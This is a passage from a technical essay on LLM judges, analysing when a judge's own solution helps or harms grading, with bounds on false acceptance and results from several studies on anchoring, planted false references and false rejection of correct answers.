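The left side is the extra share of wrong candidates that the judge catches by solving first, and the right side is the extra share of correct candidates that it wrongly rejects. On the easy set, the two sides are 0.12 and 0.03, a net gain of 90 correct verdicts per thousand. On the hard set, they are 0.035 and 0.12, a net loss of 85 per thousand.

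The matching rule affects the result through $v$, the share of matching correct answers it recognises. If $v$ were below about 83% on the easy set, the solving judge would fall below the holistic judge's 790. By the estimates above, Qwen3-14B as a matcher would be right at that threshold. In that case, a better format for final answers might help more than a better solver.

Someone who considers false acceptances worse than false rejections can multiply the left side by how many times worse they are. On the hard set, a false acceptance would have to be about 3.4 times as bad as a false rejection before solving first became the better choice. But at that ratio, rejecting every candidate would be better than using either judge.

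The right-verdict condition and the odds can also favor different judges. If $m$ on the hard set drops from 0.5 to 0.3 and nothing else changes, the solving judge gets 652 verdicts right and the holistic judge gets 625. Yet only 42% of the answers the solving judge accepts are correct, against 43% for the holistic judge, and it accepts half as many correct answers. Its higher count of right verdicts comes mainly from rejecting more answers. The holistic judge is still slightly better for someone who wants to keep the accepted answers.

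These rates depend on both the judge and the source of the candidates, because different models fail on different problems and make different mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) points out that a verifier can be excellent on random errors and still miss the ones its own generator tends to make. Testing a judge on artificial errors may therefore overstate how well it performs. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a false acceptance rate of only 2.0% for AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics solutions, but the wrong answers in that test were synthetic corruptions. Estimating $s_0$ and $m$ requires wrong answers from the model that the judge will grade.

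### Zhou's limit on false acceptance

$m$ is the hardest of these quantities to guess, but Zhou's Proposition 1 bounds the false acceptance rate without using it. If a judge produces its final answer independently of the candidate and accepts only on an exact match, its false acceptance rate is at most one minus its solve rate. Zhou defines the solve rate here as the judge's accuracy on problems where the candidate is wrong, so the bound is $1 - s_0$.

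If the candidate is wrong and the judge's answer matches it exactly, the judge's answer is wrong too. Every false acceptance is therefore also a solving error, so there can't be more false acceptances than solving errors. In the formula $(1-s_0)\,m$, this limit holds because $m$ can't exceed 1. False acceptances reach the limit on yes/no questions and usually stay well below it on questions with many possible wrong answers.

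This argument doesn't assume independence. Suppose a judge sees the candidate's answer and copies it every time. It accepts 100% of the wrong candidates, but its own answers to those problems are all wrong, so its solve rate there is zero and the limit is 100%. The inequality still holds. Under exact matching, it holds for any judge, provided that the solve rate is calculated from the answers the judge actually compared with the candidates.

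Independence becomes necessary when someone measures the solve rate in a separate call, without showing the judge the candidate, and uses that rate in the inequality. The copying judge might solve 93% of the problems when it works alone. The formula would then give an upper bound of 7% on the false acceptance rate, while the real rate was 100%. Blind solving avoids this problem because the software compares the candidate's answer with the one from the separate call.

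The limit also doesn't cover how the judge grades correct candidates. On the invented hard set, the judge easily satisfies the proposition, with an actual false acceptance rate of 0.4 against a limit of 0.8, but its verdicts are still worthless.

Corollary 1 uses the limit to test for candidate anchoring. If exact matching decides the verdict and the false acceptance rate exceeds one minus the *blind* solve rate, the candidate must have influenced the judge's answers. The logic is sound, but Zhou applies it to the recompute judge, whose false acceptance rate of 0.719 exceeds a ceiling of 0.07. That judge's verdict came from a score, so the exact-match premise does not hold.

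The ceiling of 0.07 has a problem of its own. It comes from a solve rate of 0.93 over the whole GSM8K test set, whereas the proposition needs the rate on problems where the candidate is wrong. We can estimate that rate from other figures in the paper. About 80% of the candidates were wrong, and the blind solver accepted 97% of the correct ones, so $s_1$ was about 0.97. For the overall rate to come out at 0.93, $s_0$ must have been about 0.92:

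$$0.2 \times 0.97 + 0.8 \times 0.92 = 0.93$$

The ceiling should therefore be about 0.08, which is not an important change. The difference is small because the candidate model, whose reasoning Zhou had suppressed, failed on most problems, including many that the judge found easy. The same figures give a rough value for $m$. Blind solving had a false acceptance rate of about 0.01, so when the judge and the candidate were both wrong, their answers matched perhaps one time in seven or eight.

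On the invented easy set, the substitution would make the ceiling much too low. The judge's overall solve rate there is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, which suggests a ceiling of 0.26, but the correct ceiling is 0.5. If the judge and the candidates shared most of their mistakes, with an $m$ of 0.8, a blind solver would have a false acceptance rate of 0.4. Anyone comparing that rate with 0.26 would conclude that the candidate had anchored the judge, even though the judge had never seen it. Zhou warns that strongly correlated errors would loosen the bound. Such errors can't push the blind solver's false acceptance rate above $1-s_0$, but they can make $s_0$ much lower than the overall solve rate.

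Corollary 2 converts the excess over the ceiling into an amount of information. Call the excess $\Delta$, which is 0.719 − 0.07 = 0.649 for the recompute judge. Zhou takes the probabilities of the judge's possible answers with a particular candidate in view and compares them with the same probabilities averaged over candidates. Some answer probabilities must differ by at least $\Delta$ on average. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns a difference in probabilities into a minimum amount of information, and the result is

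$$I \ge 2\Delta^2 = 0.84 \text{ nats} \approx 1.2 \text{ bits}$$

where $I$ is the information that the judge's answer carries about the candidate once the question is known.

This corollary doesn't hold when $\Delta$ uses a blind solve rate, even if exact matching decides the verdict. The proof averages the judge's answers over the candidates the judge was shown, so it uses the solve rate *with candidates in view*, and by the argument above, the false acceptance rate can't exceed one minus that rate. Suppose each question always comes with the same wrong candidate, and the judge copies it. The question then determines the candidate, so the judge's answer adds no information about it, and $I$ is zero. But with a blind solve rate of 0.93, $\Delta$ is also 0.93, and the formula gives an $I$ of at least 1.7 nats.

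We can repair the argument by comparing the judge's answers when it sees the candidate with its answers when it doesn't. If the recompute judge had accepted only on a match, 0.84 nats would then be a lower bound on how far the candidate shifted the judge's answers on average, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. This shift is arguably what we want to know about anchoring.

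## What the measurements show when the judge is right and when it is wrong

The formulas in the last section don't cover a judge that has its own solution in the prompt and still decides the verdict itself. Measuring how much the solution helps or hurts such a judge requires an experiment that separates the questions the judge can answer from those it can't. Krumdick and colleagues and Lin and colleagues each ran one. In both experiments, a judge's own solution could help when it was right, but the amount of harm from a wrong solution differed between them.

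### Expert labels for 1,200 answers

Krumdick and colleagues gave their 160 finance questions, along with the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, to six models ranging from the very small Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o. Each of the 1,200 answers received three human labels, chosen from "correct", "incorrect" and "not sure". For the finance questions, the annotators were the professionals who had written them. They consulted the human-written solution and marked an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers with no clear consensus, which left 1,036.

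Five of the six models then served as judges, all but Gemma 2 2B, which couldn't keep to the required format. The judges had also answered the questions themselves, so the human labels show which questions each judge answered correctly. Each judge graded the answers with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with a human-written reference. It could reason before giving a verdict, and the researchers took the majority verdict from five runs.

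They measured agreement between judge and experts with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the judge and the experts agree. $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each gave "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts at their actual rates but ignored the answers. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. A judge that accepts every answer or rejects every answer scores 0.

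The next table shows results from the April 2026 version of the preprint for two judges grading one answer at a time. The margins of error are 0.13 to 0.14 on the questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly and 0.06 to 0.10 elsewhere.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
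| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |

GPT-4o's verdicts were barely better than chance on questions it had answered wrongly. Agreement hardly changed when it was given its own wrong answer as a reference, but rose to 0.81 with a human reference. Three other judges showed the same pattern. Without a human reference, none of the five judges exceeded 0.23 agreement on the questions it had answered wrongly.

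More surprisingly, a judge's own answer made little difference even when it was right. GPT-4o gained 0.06, Llama lost 0.07, and the five judges gained 0.02 on average. These differences are about the size of the margins of error or smaller.

The rows in this table are hard to compare because kappa depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers. A judge that errs on 10% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the answers are correct, and 0.59 if nine in ten are. This may explain why GPT-4o, when given a human reference, has a higher kappa on the questions it failed (0.81) than on those it solved (0.59), since most of the other models probably also succeeded where GPT-4o did. Comparisons along a row are safer, because the answers stay the same and only the reference changes.

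### Choosing between two answers

The researchers also built 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer from different models, and asked the judges to pick the correct one. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. Every pair has the same mix of correct and incorrect answers, so here we can compare a judge's successes with its failures.

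| Judge | Right: no reference | Right: own answer | Right: human | Wrong: no reference | Wrong: own answer | Wrong: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

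("Right" and "wrong" refer to the judge's own answer to the question.)

This time, agreement rose for all five judges when the judge's own answer was right, by 0.12 on average. When the answer was wrong, agreement fell for four judges and stayed the same for Phi 4, with an average loss of 0.07. If we ignore ties, GPT-4o's kappa of 0.30 means it picked the correct answer about 65% of the time. That dropped to about 58% when it was given its own wrong answer and rose to about 92% when it was given a human reference.

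It makes sense that a wrong reference hurts more in pairs. The correct answer can never match a wrong reference, but the incorrect one might. A judge that follows the reference will therefore either choose the incorrect answer or have no basis for choosing. In single grading, the same judge would still reject most incorrect answers, because they don't match the wrong reference either, and the experts would agree with those rejections.

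The gain and the loss nearly cancel for GPT-4o. It answered about 70% of the questions correctly, so if the pairs divide in the same proportion, it gains roughly 0.7 × 0.08 and loses roughly 0.3 × 0.14, a net change of about +0.01. Phi 4 answered only about 57% of the questions correctly but has a much larger net gain, because it gained 0.21 on those and lost nothing on the rest. To decide whether a judge should see its own answer, we therefore need to know both its solve rate and how well it judges without that answer.

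### What makes a reference useful

Human references helped the judges more than their own answers did, even on questions the judges had answered correctly. This may be because people write clearer references. Krumdick and colleagues tested this on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly. They gave all five judges either the human reference or GPT-4o's answer, which experts had confirmed. Agreement was 0.69 with the human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers and 0.46 with no reference. A confirmed model answer therefore raised agreement about two thirds as much as a human reference did, and the margins of error around 0.69 and 0.61 overlap.

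The researchers conclude that a reference's correctness matters more than who wrote it, and they recommend that people at least check model-written references before using them. Checking an answer should take less time than writing one, but it still requires an expert. Self-generated references were appealing because they didn't require one.

The same group's audit of MT-Bench shows what can happen without a check. It found faults in 15 of GPT-4's 40 references for mathematics and reasoning. The benchmark's software supplies these references by default, so every judge that ran with the standard settings received the faulty ones. Some of the 15 had a wrong final answer. Others, which the researchers call inconsistent, had a correct final answer but invalid reasoning. The inconsistent references would not affect a rule that matches only final answers, but a judge that reads the whole reference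 could mark down a candidate for reasoning correctly.

A good reference can also make up for a weaker judge. In single grading, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references had a kappa of about 0.55 whether or not it could answer the question itself. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, had a kappa without references of 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on questions it couldn't.

### Eleven judges and the habit of saying "correct"

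Lin and colleagues covered more models and more kinds of questions but collected no new expert labels. Eleven judges from the Llama, Mistral, Gemini and Gemma families graded answers from three weaker models on 21 tasks, with 100 questions per task. Fourteen of the tasks are subjects from MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question.

Both prompts in this experiment tell the judge to solve the question independently, step by step. The baseline is a recompute prompt, and the alternative adds the answer the judge wrote in an earlier call without the candidate. So the experiment measures the effect of adding a separately written answer to a recompute prompt, and doesn't compare solving first with holistic judgment.

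The raw results look dramatic. The researchers scored the judges with F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct (precision, $P$) with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts (recall, $R$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On MMLU Pro with the baseline prompt, the judges scored between 86% and 91% on questions they could answer and between 33% and 55% on the others. This gap doesn't by itself show that a model can't judge answers to questions it can't solve.

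Lin and colleagues warn against this conclusion, because the judges also tend to say "correct" too often. On MMLU Pro, the share of answers they called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points above the true share. This bias alone can create the gap. For example, a judge might accept every answer without reading it, while the candidates are right on 80% of the questions the judge can solve, which tend to be easy, and on 20% of the ones it can't. Its recall would be 100% on both sets, and its precision would be 80% and 20%, giving F1 scores of 89% and 33%. These invented shares reproduce the observed gap quite well, even though the judge's knowledge doesn't affect its verdicts.

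The results for individual judges fit this explanation. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest judges, has the best F1 score on questions that the judge had failed, at 55%. It probably failed many fairly easy questions that the candidates had answered correctly, so its verdicts of "correct" on those questions were often right. On GSM8K, the judges failed so few questions that the corresponding scores range from 0% to 91% and mean very little.

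To remove the influence of the candidate's answer, the researchers calculated a partial correlation. For each item they recorded whether the judge answered the question correctly ($G$), whether its verdict was right ($J$) and whether the candidate was correct ($A$). From the ordinary correlations between these, they computed

$$r_{GJ\mid A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{JA}^2)}}$$

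One paper measured the partial correlation between solving and judging, which is the linear relation that remains after subtracting what the candidate's correctness explains about each. For 11 judges on three sets of questions, it was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never above 0.5. The paper concludes that judging ability is largely independent of solving ability.

That reading of the numbers seems too strong to me, because correlations between yes/no variables are small even when the practical difference is large. For example, a judge might solve 60% of the questions and give the right verdict on 85% of those and 60% of the rest. Anyone using this judge would want to know which questions it can solve, yet the correlation between solving a question and judging it correctly is only 0.28, which is weak on the paper's scale.

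Adding the judge's own answer to the prompt raised these correlations by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 were then above 0.5. But a higher correlation doesn't mean better grading. If a judge strictly follows its own answers to yes/no questions, the correlation is 1, even if it solves only half the questions and so grades no better than chance.

The largest increases came from tasks similar to that case. In MT-Bench Writing, the "question" was a comparison of two pieces of writing, which the judge answered with "A", "B" or "tie". It then assessed whether another model had chosen correctly. With only three possible answers, the judge's own choice nearly determines its verdict. The average increase there was 0.52, against 0.29 on MMLU Pro and 0.26 on GSM8K. The higher correlation has a narrower use, which Lin and colleagues also recommend. Once judges follow their own answers, a developer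 can use the solve rate to choose among them.

### Where the judge's own answer improved the grading

The F1 scores are better evidence of whether the grading improved. On MMLU Pro, adding the judge's own answer raised the overall score for judges that solved more than about 50% of the questions, though Lin and colleagues say this threshold will differ between datasets. Strict matching on ten-option questions begins to carry information at a much lower solve rate, near the 10% expected from guessing. The threshold is higher here because the judge's own answer had to improve on a baseline that already worked reasonably well.

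The improvement came from catching wrong answers. On MMLU Pro questions that the judge could solve but the candidate had got wrong, scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.75 with the recompute prompt and from 0.78 to 0.97 with the judge's own answer added. The paper's text calls these F1 scores, but its captions call them accuracies, and its F1 formula would give zero on a set with no correct candidates. The false acceptance rate fell by a large amount on either reading. It fell from 25–54% to 3–22% if the scores are accuracies, and from 40–70% to 6–36% if they are F1 scores for the label "incorrect".

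The baseline figures are also some of the best evidence of candidate anchoring. These judges had found the right option when they worked alone, and the grading prompt told them to solve the question again, yet they accepted at least a quarter of the wrong answers. Both calls asked for step-by-step work, so unequal room to reason is less likely to explain the result than in Zhou's comparison. Some of the judges' right answers must have been lucky guesses, but the questions had too many options for luck to explain much of the acceptance of wrong answers.

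On questions the judge had answered incorrectly, showing it its own answer made the grading worse. Lin and colleagues attribute this to false rejections, which they name as a risk of their method. With the recompute prompt, judges were good at approving correct answers and bad at catching wrong ones, so whether a verdict was correct depended mainly on whether the candidate was right. When judges saw their own answers, it depended mainly on whether the judge was right.

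### Why the harm appears in one experiment and not the other

In single grading, a wrong self-generated reference did harm in Lin and colleagues' experiment but had almost no effect in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment. Much of this difference may come from how the two teams scored the judges.

Suppose a judge grades 100 candidate answers to questions it failed, and 20 of the answers are correct. If it accepts all 100, its kappa is 0 and its F1 score is 33%. If it rejects all 100, its kappa is still 0 but its F1 score falls to 0%. A wrong reference pushes a judge from accepting too much to rejecting too much, because correct answers never match the reference and wrong ones often don't. This change could therefore sharply lower F1 without changing kappa. GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it failed was already only 0.16, so it could hardly fall much further.

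The single-grading figures are also imprecise. GPT-4o failed only about 60 of the 200 questions, and each kappa has a margin of error of 0.14. The loss seen in pairs was also 0.14, so a real loss of that size in single grading could go undetected.

The tasks probably matter as well, because a long finance answer can be only partly wrong, while a wrong multiple-choice answer names the wrong option entirely. For example, one of the expert questions asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. Total payments are $21,000, so the yearly expense is $10,500 and the expense for the first nine months is $7,875. The company has paid $3,000, so it must also record the $4,875 it still owes. A judge that calculates the $7,875 but forgets the $4,875 is wrong under the experts' strict rule, but its answer would still help it catch a candidate that got the expense wrong.

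Differences in the prompts are a less convincing explanation. Without a reference, Krumdick and colleagues asked the judge to evaluate the answer directly, while the baseline of Lin and colleagues already told it to solve the question. A judge that really solves the question each time should gain and lose little from seeing its earlier solution, so the effect should have been smaller in Lin and colleagues' experiment. It was larger, which again suggests that the recompute prompt often didn't produce an independent solution. However, the prompt with the reference told the judge to focus solely on the final answer, which may have made it follow its own answer more closely.

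### Does a better solver make a better judge?

Models that are better at solving problems are generally better at judging answers. Lin and colleagues found that models with higher solve rates also had higher judging scores on MMLU Pro and the mathematics tasks, although the trend was weaker on several of the chat tasks. They cite *JudgeBench* as finding a strong correlation between solving and judging, and Zeng and colleagues, in *MR-GSM8K* (2025), as arguing that the two abilities don't necessarily go together.

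*JudgeBench* is a demanding test of this question because it measures correctness rather than style. According to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it contains 350 difficult pairs of answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, labelled by objective correctness. The survey reports that GPT-4o often did only slightly better than guessing and that reward models were 59–64% accurate. Reward models are trained on preference data to score each answer, so they don't write out their own solution first. Their accuracy is modest, since guessing would score 50%, but a judge evidently can pick up some signs of correctness without solving the problem in writing.

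*JudgeBench* compares models using a fixed prompt, that of the Arena-Hard judge, which writes its own answer before comparing the two candidates. The results of Lin and colleagues suggest that showing a judge its own answer strengthens the relation between solving and judging, so part of any correlation in *JudgeBench* may come from the prompt and not reflect how the two are related without it. Comparing this judge with the benchmark's simpler "Vanilla" judge doesn't isolate the effect of the judge's own answer, because the Vanilla judge doesn't have to explain its choice. A difference between them could come from that answer or just from having to write something before the verdict.

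Krumdick and colleagues' pairwise comparisons give a clearer answer for a single model. Without a reference, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on those it couldn't. A habit of saying "correct" can't explain this gap, because the judge has to choose one answer from each pair. With a human reference, the kappas rose to 0.92 and 0.83, so most of the gap disappeared. The gap therefore arose mainly because GPT-4o didn't have the right answer, rather than because answers to hard questions are harder to assess.

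Still, 0.30 is better than chance, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.39. These judges could recognise a correct answer to some questions they had failed themselves, perhaps because they could see in a good derivation what they had missed. Their own wrong answers then reduced this ability, by about half for GPT-4o. Phi 4 scored −0.08, so it showed no such ability to begin with.

### Newer judges

None of the judges in these two experiments is a current reasoning model. Krumdick and colleagues explain that each additional model needs another round of expert labelling, so they chose models of various sizes and families rather than the latest releases. Their public dataset would reduce the work of a replication, since a new judge could grade the existing answers against the existing labels. Someone would still have to check the new judge's own answers to find out which questions it got wrong.

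A bigger problem is that a stronger judge would fail too few questions. A model that solved 95% of the 200 questions would fail only ten, and six candidates for each would give at most 60 answers to grade. GPT-4o failed about six times as many questions, and the margins of error were already wide. To learn how a stronger judge behaves when it is wrong, researchers will need harder questions that experts can still answer reliably.

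## Correct answers marked wrong because they differ from the judge's

A judge that only reads the candidate answer tends to accept too many wrong answers. *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small models as judges, found that 60–65% of the errors made by its three best judges were false acceptances. A judge that has its own answer has a reason to reject any candidate that differs from it. But a correct candidate can differ because the judge's answer is wrong, because both answers are right but written differently, or because the question has more than one right answer. A better solver helps only with the first of these problems.

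### Telling the causes apart in a log

If a grading log records the question, the judge's final answer, the candidate's final answer and the verdict, grouping its entries by question shows a different pattern for each cause.

| Cause | Question | Judge's answer | Rejected correct answer | Pattern in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's solution is wrong | Area of the MT-Bench triangle | 0 | 3 | The judge rejects every correct candidate, and those candidates agree with each other |
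| Different notation | Chance of heads with a fair coin | 1/2 | 0.5 | The judge accepts 1/2 but rejects 0.5 and 50% |
| Several right answers | Name a prime between 20 and 30 | 23 | 29 | The judge accepts 23 and rejects 29, though both are prime |

Converting both answers to decimals shows whether they differ only in notation, and checking each against the conditions in the question shows whether both are right. An error in the judge's solution is harder to confirm, because a judge that makes the same mistake every time will repeat it when asked again. Someone has to check the answer another way, such as by plotting the triangle in a geometry problem.

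In the earlier formulas, a wrong solution lowers $s_1$ and a notation mismatch lowers the matching factor $v$. Those formulas assumed one right answer per question. Having several right answers has much the same effect as a low $v$. For example, if 23 and 29 are both correct, and the judge and the candidates each choose one at random, the judge rejects half of the correct candidates.

A difference in method matters only if the judge reads the working. The judge might then reject a solution that uses the right angle to find a triangle's area, because the judge's own solution used the coordinate formula. On competition mathematics, the judges in *SLMJury* occasionally rejected correct solutions with uncommon notation or non-standard derivations.

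A wrong program can be hard to notice because it is mostly right. In one of Gozel's tasks, the judge wrote a duration parser that accepted malformed input, so a correct parser would have differed from it only on malformed strings.

### Planting a wrong solution

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested how strong judges react to a wrong solution that someone else supplies. They used 1,151 questions from British school exams and university textbooks. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, three human markers graded them, and the majority mark was the standard.

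Five models graded every answer under three conditions: with no solution, with the official solution and with a deliberately false one. The paper calls the first condition "blind", but it is a holistic judgment, unrelated to blind solving. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by altering the official answer in one of five ways: shifting it by a factor of ten, flipping the sign, doubling the main number, replacing a zero or swapping a multiple-choice option.

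In the next table, the error is the average gap between the judge's mark and the human mark, as a share of the marks available. The rank correlation is 1 if the judge puts the answers in the same order as the humans and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Judge | Error: no solution | Error: official | Error: false | Rank: no solution | Rank: official | Rank: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
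| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 0.803 | 0.863 | 0.640 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 0.820 | 0.885 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 | 0.845 | 0.873 | 0.744 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.817 | 0.589 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.619 |

The official solution helped every judge, and the false one raised every judge's error to roughly 2 to 3.4 times its level with no solution. Kappa, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones, shows the same pattern. It ranged from 0.78 to 0.87 with no solution, from 0.85 to 0.91 with the official one and from 0.67 to 0.82 with the false one.

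Much of the extra error came from correct answers. The false solution produced a cluster of answers on which the five judges' average mark was off by 80–100% of the marks available. In these cases, the judges gave almost no marks to a correct answer because it differed from the false solution. The human markers gave full marks to 652 answers, so a judge could only err on those by withholding marks. The judges withheld about 4–12% of the marks when given no solution or the official one, and about 29–60% when given the false one. On five multi-step questions, all five judges gave zero to an answer that the human markers had given full marks.

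Even so, the judges credited many correct answers that contradicted the false solution. A judge that always followed the false solution would have given zero to nearly every answer, right or wrong, and its marks would hardly have ranked them. But the paper's abstract goes too far when it says that false solutions leave the ranking intact, since the rank correlations fell by 0.10 to 0.20 compared with no solution.

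Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the models defer to a reference and don't evaluate the physics independently. The prompt accounts for some of this deference, because the judge had to mark strictly by comparison with the supplied solution and reply with a single number and no working. A judge allowed to recompute the answer in its reply might have noticed more of the planted errors.

The experiment shows that a wrong answer in the reference slot can make a strong judge reject work it would otherwise have credited. The self-generated reference procedure puts the judge's own solution in that slot. But the experiment doesn't measure self-anchoring, because the judges hadn't written the false solutions. They could probably have solved many of these questions, so they often had a right answer to compare with the planted one. A judge whose own solution is wrong usually has no right answer to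 compare it with. Mechanically changing a reference answer can also leave working that no longer supports it, whereas a judge's own wrong answer usually comes with an argument that leads to it.

We can still use the figures for a rough estimate. Suppose that a judge's own solution acts like the official one when it is right and like the planted one when it is wrong. Writing $E$ for the error in each condition, the judge needs a solve rate above

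$$s = \frac{E_{\text{false}} - E_{\text{none}}}{E_{\text{false}} - E_{\text{official}}}$$

before seeing its own solution reduces its error. This gives about 70% for Claude Opus 4.5, 84% for GPT-5.2 and 96% for Grok 4.1. Grok's threshold is so high because the official solution barely helped it, while the false one did more harm than it did to any other judge. The estimate treats mistakes as if they fell evenly on all questions. In practice they fall on the harder ones, where fewer candidates are correct and a wrong solution has fewer right answers to reject.

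### Judges that override the reference

Lee and colleagues found what looks like the opposite behaviour. They took factual questions from four datasets and replaced each reference answer with a wrong one, either another answer of the same type from the dataset (a random swap) or a credible wrong answer written by GPT-5 (a plausible swap). They then gave thirteen judges two candidates for each question, one stating the true answer and one stating the false reference. The judges had to grade by the supplied reference, so the right verdict was to accept the false answer and reject the true one.

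Many judges didn't do this. In one example, the question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference answer and the candidate's answer are both Bing Russell. The judge reasoned that the enemy is Shere Khan and marked the candidate wrong. Accuracy dropped most on SciQ, a set of science questions. The table shows results for four judges on that set after random swaps.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, false reference | Accepted the false answer that matched | Rejected the true answer that did not |
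|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

The last column bears on false rejection because it shows a correct candidate graded against a wrong reference, as in the physics experiment. Here, though, the paper counts rejection as the right verdict. GPT-4o rejected 85.5% of the true answers and nearly all the false ones. It disregarded the reference when the candidate repeated something absurd, but still penalised the true answer for not matching the reference. Qwen 2.5 72B mostly relied on its own knowledge and accepted the true answer 77% of the time. That counts as a failure in this experiment, but it would be desirable in a judge whose own reference might be wrong.

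The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A judge can override a false reference by rejecting a candidate that matches it, but this does nothing to protect correct candidates. GPT-5 followed the reference almost completely in both cases, and its accuracy dropped by 3 points or less on every dataset, although Lee and colleagues describe substantial drops for all judges. The judges in the physics study are about as recent as GPT-5 or newer, which may be one reason they deferred so much.

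The loss of accuracy also depends on how credible the wrong reference is. On SciQ, random swaps lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 48.7 points, but plausible swaps lowered it by only 22.0. Asking it to reason step by step raised the loss from random swaps to 66.2 points and reduced the loss from plausible ones to 17.8. The researchers read 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a right verdict on a random swap into a wrong one, and in every case the judge had used its own knowledge to argue against the reference. The physics errors, such as a doubled number, are closer to plausible swaps, and a judge's own wrong answer is even more credible to it.

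### Does a judge's own mistake bind it more tightly?

A judge might mark a correct answer wrong because it believes its own, different answer or because it wrote that answer. These reasons are easy to confuse, but an experiment can separate them. The existing evidence is stronger for belief than for authorship.

Lee and colleagues directly tested the effect of a judge's own beliefs. They found questions on which a judge's answer disagreed with the dataset's and used the judge's answer as the reference. The gap in accuracy between original and replaced references nearly disappeared, as judges followed references that stated their own mistakes about as reliably as they followed the dataset's answers. Some of these "mistakes" were arguably acceptable, though. For example, the dataset's word for the separation of church and state was "separationism", and GPT-4o had answered "secularism".

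The closest experiment on authorship didn't involve grading. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them advice attributed to another model and let them answer again. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. The researchers liken this to the choice-supportive bias seen in human decisions. Seeing the earlier answer made the model less likely to change it, but authorship may not be the reason, since an answer from someone else might have had the same effect.

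Studies of self-correction do vary the source of the text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own output or in text from outside, and most models corrected the outside error more often. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the resulting "blind-spot rate" averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, and adding "Wait" after the error cut it by 89.3%. So the models could often find the error but didn't check for it without a cue.

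If authorship matters in this way, its effect should depend on the grading procedure. With a recompute prompt, the judge works out its solution in the same reply as its verdict. When the solution is instead used as a self-generated reference, the software pastes it into a new prompt, usually without saying who wrote it. The judge then receives it as outside text, which might make the judge more willing to correct its own mistake. None of this applies when a matching rule decides the verdict.

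Kumaran and colleagues, however, found that models give too much weight to advice that contradicts them, and a candidate answer that differs from the judge's is similar to such advice. An official solution also carries authority that the judge's own attempt lacks. Lin and colleagues found losses on questions the judge had failed, which shows that a judge's own wrong solution does harm, but they did not compare it with a wrong solution from another source.

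A direct test would start with questions that the judge gets wrong in a separate call. The researchers would save each wrong solution and have the judge grade several correct candidates with the same text under four conditions:

- as the judge's own earlier turn in the conversation
- in the prompt, described as the judge's earlier solution
- in the prompt, described as another model's solution
- in the prompt, described as the official solution

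The text is the same in all these conditions, so any difference in the false rejection rate comes from where the solution appears and whose it is said to be. A fifth condition would measure belief by using a different wrong solution that the judge had not produced, of similar length and with equally coherent working. The test also needs a condition without any solution, and some wrong candidates, because otherwise a judge that rejects everything would look strongly anchored. Distinguishing a 30% false rejection rate from a 40% one takes about 350 correct candidates per condition if each condition uses different candidates, and probably fewer if every candidate goes through all the conditions.

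I expect the judge's own mistake to influence its grading more than a planted one would, mainly because the judge has no better answer to compare it with. I'm much less sure whether the judge would also treat the same text differently depending on who wrote it.

### Right answers in another form

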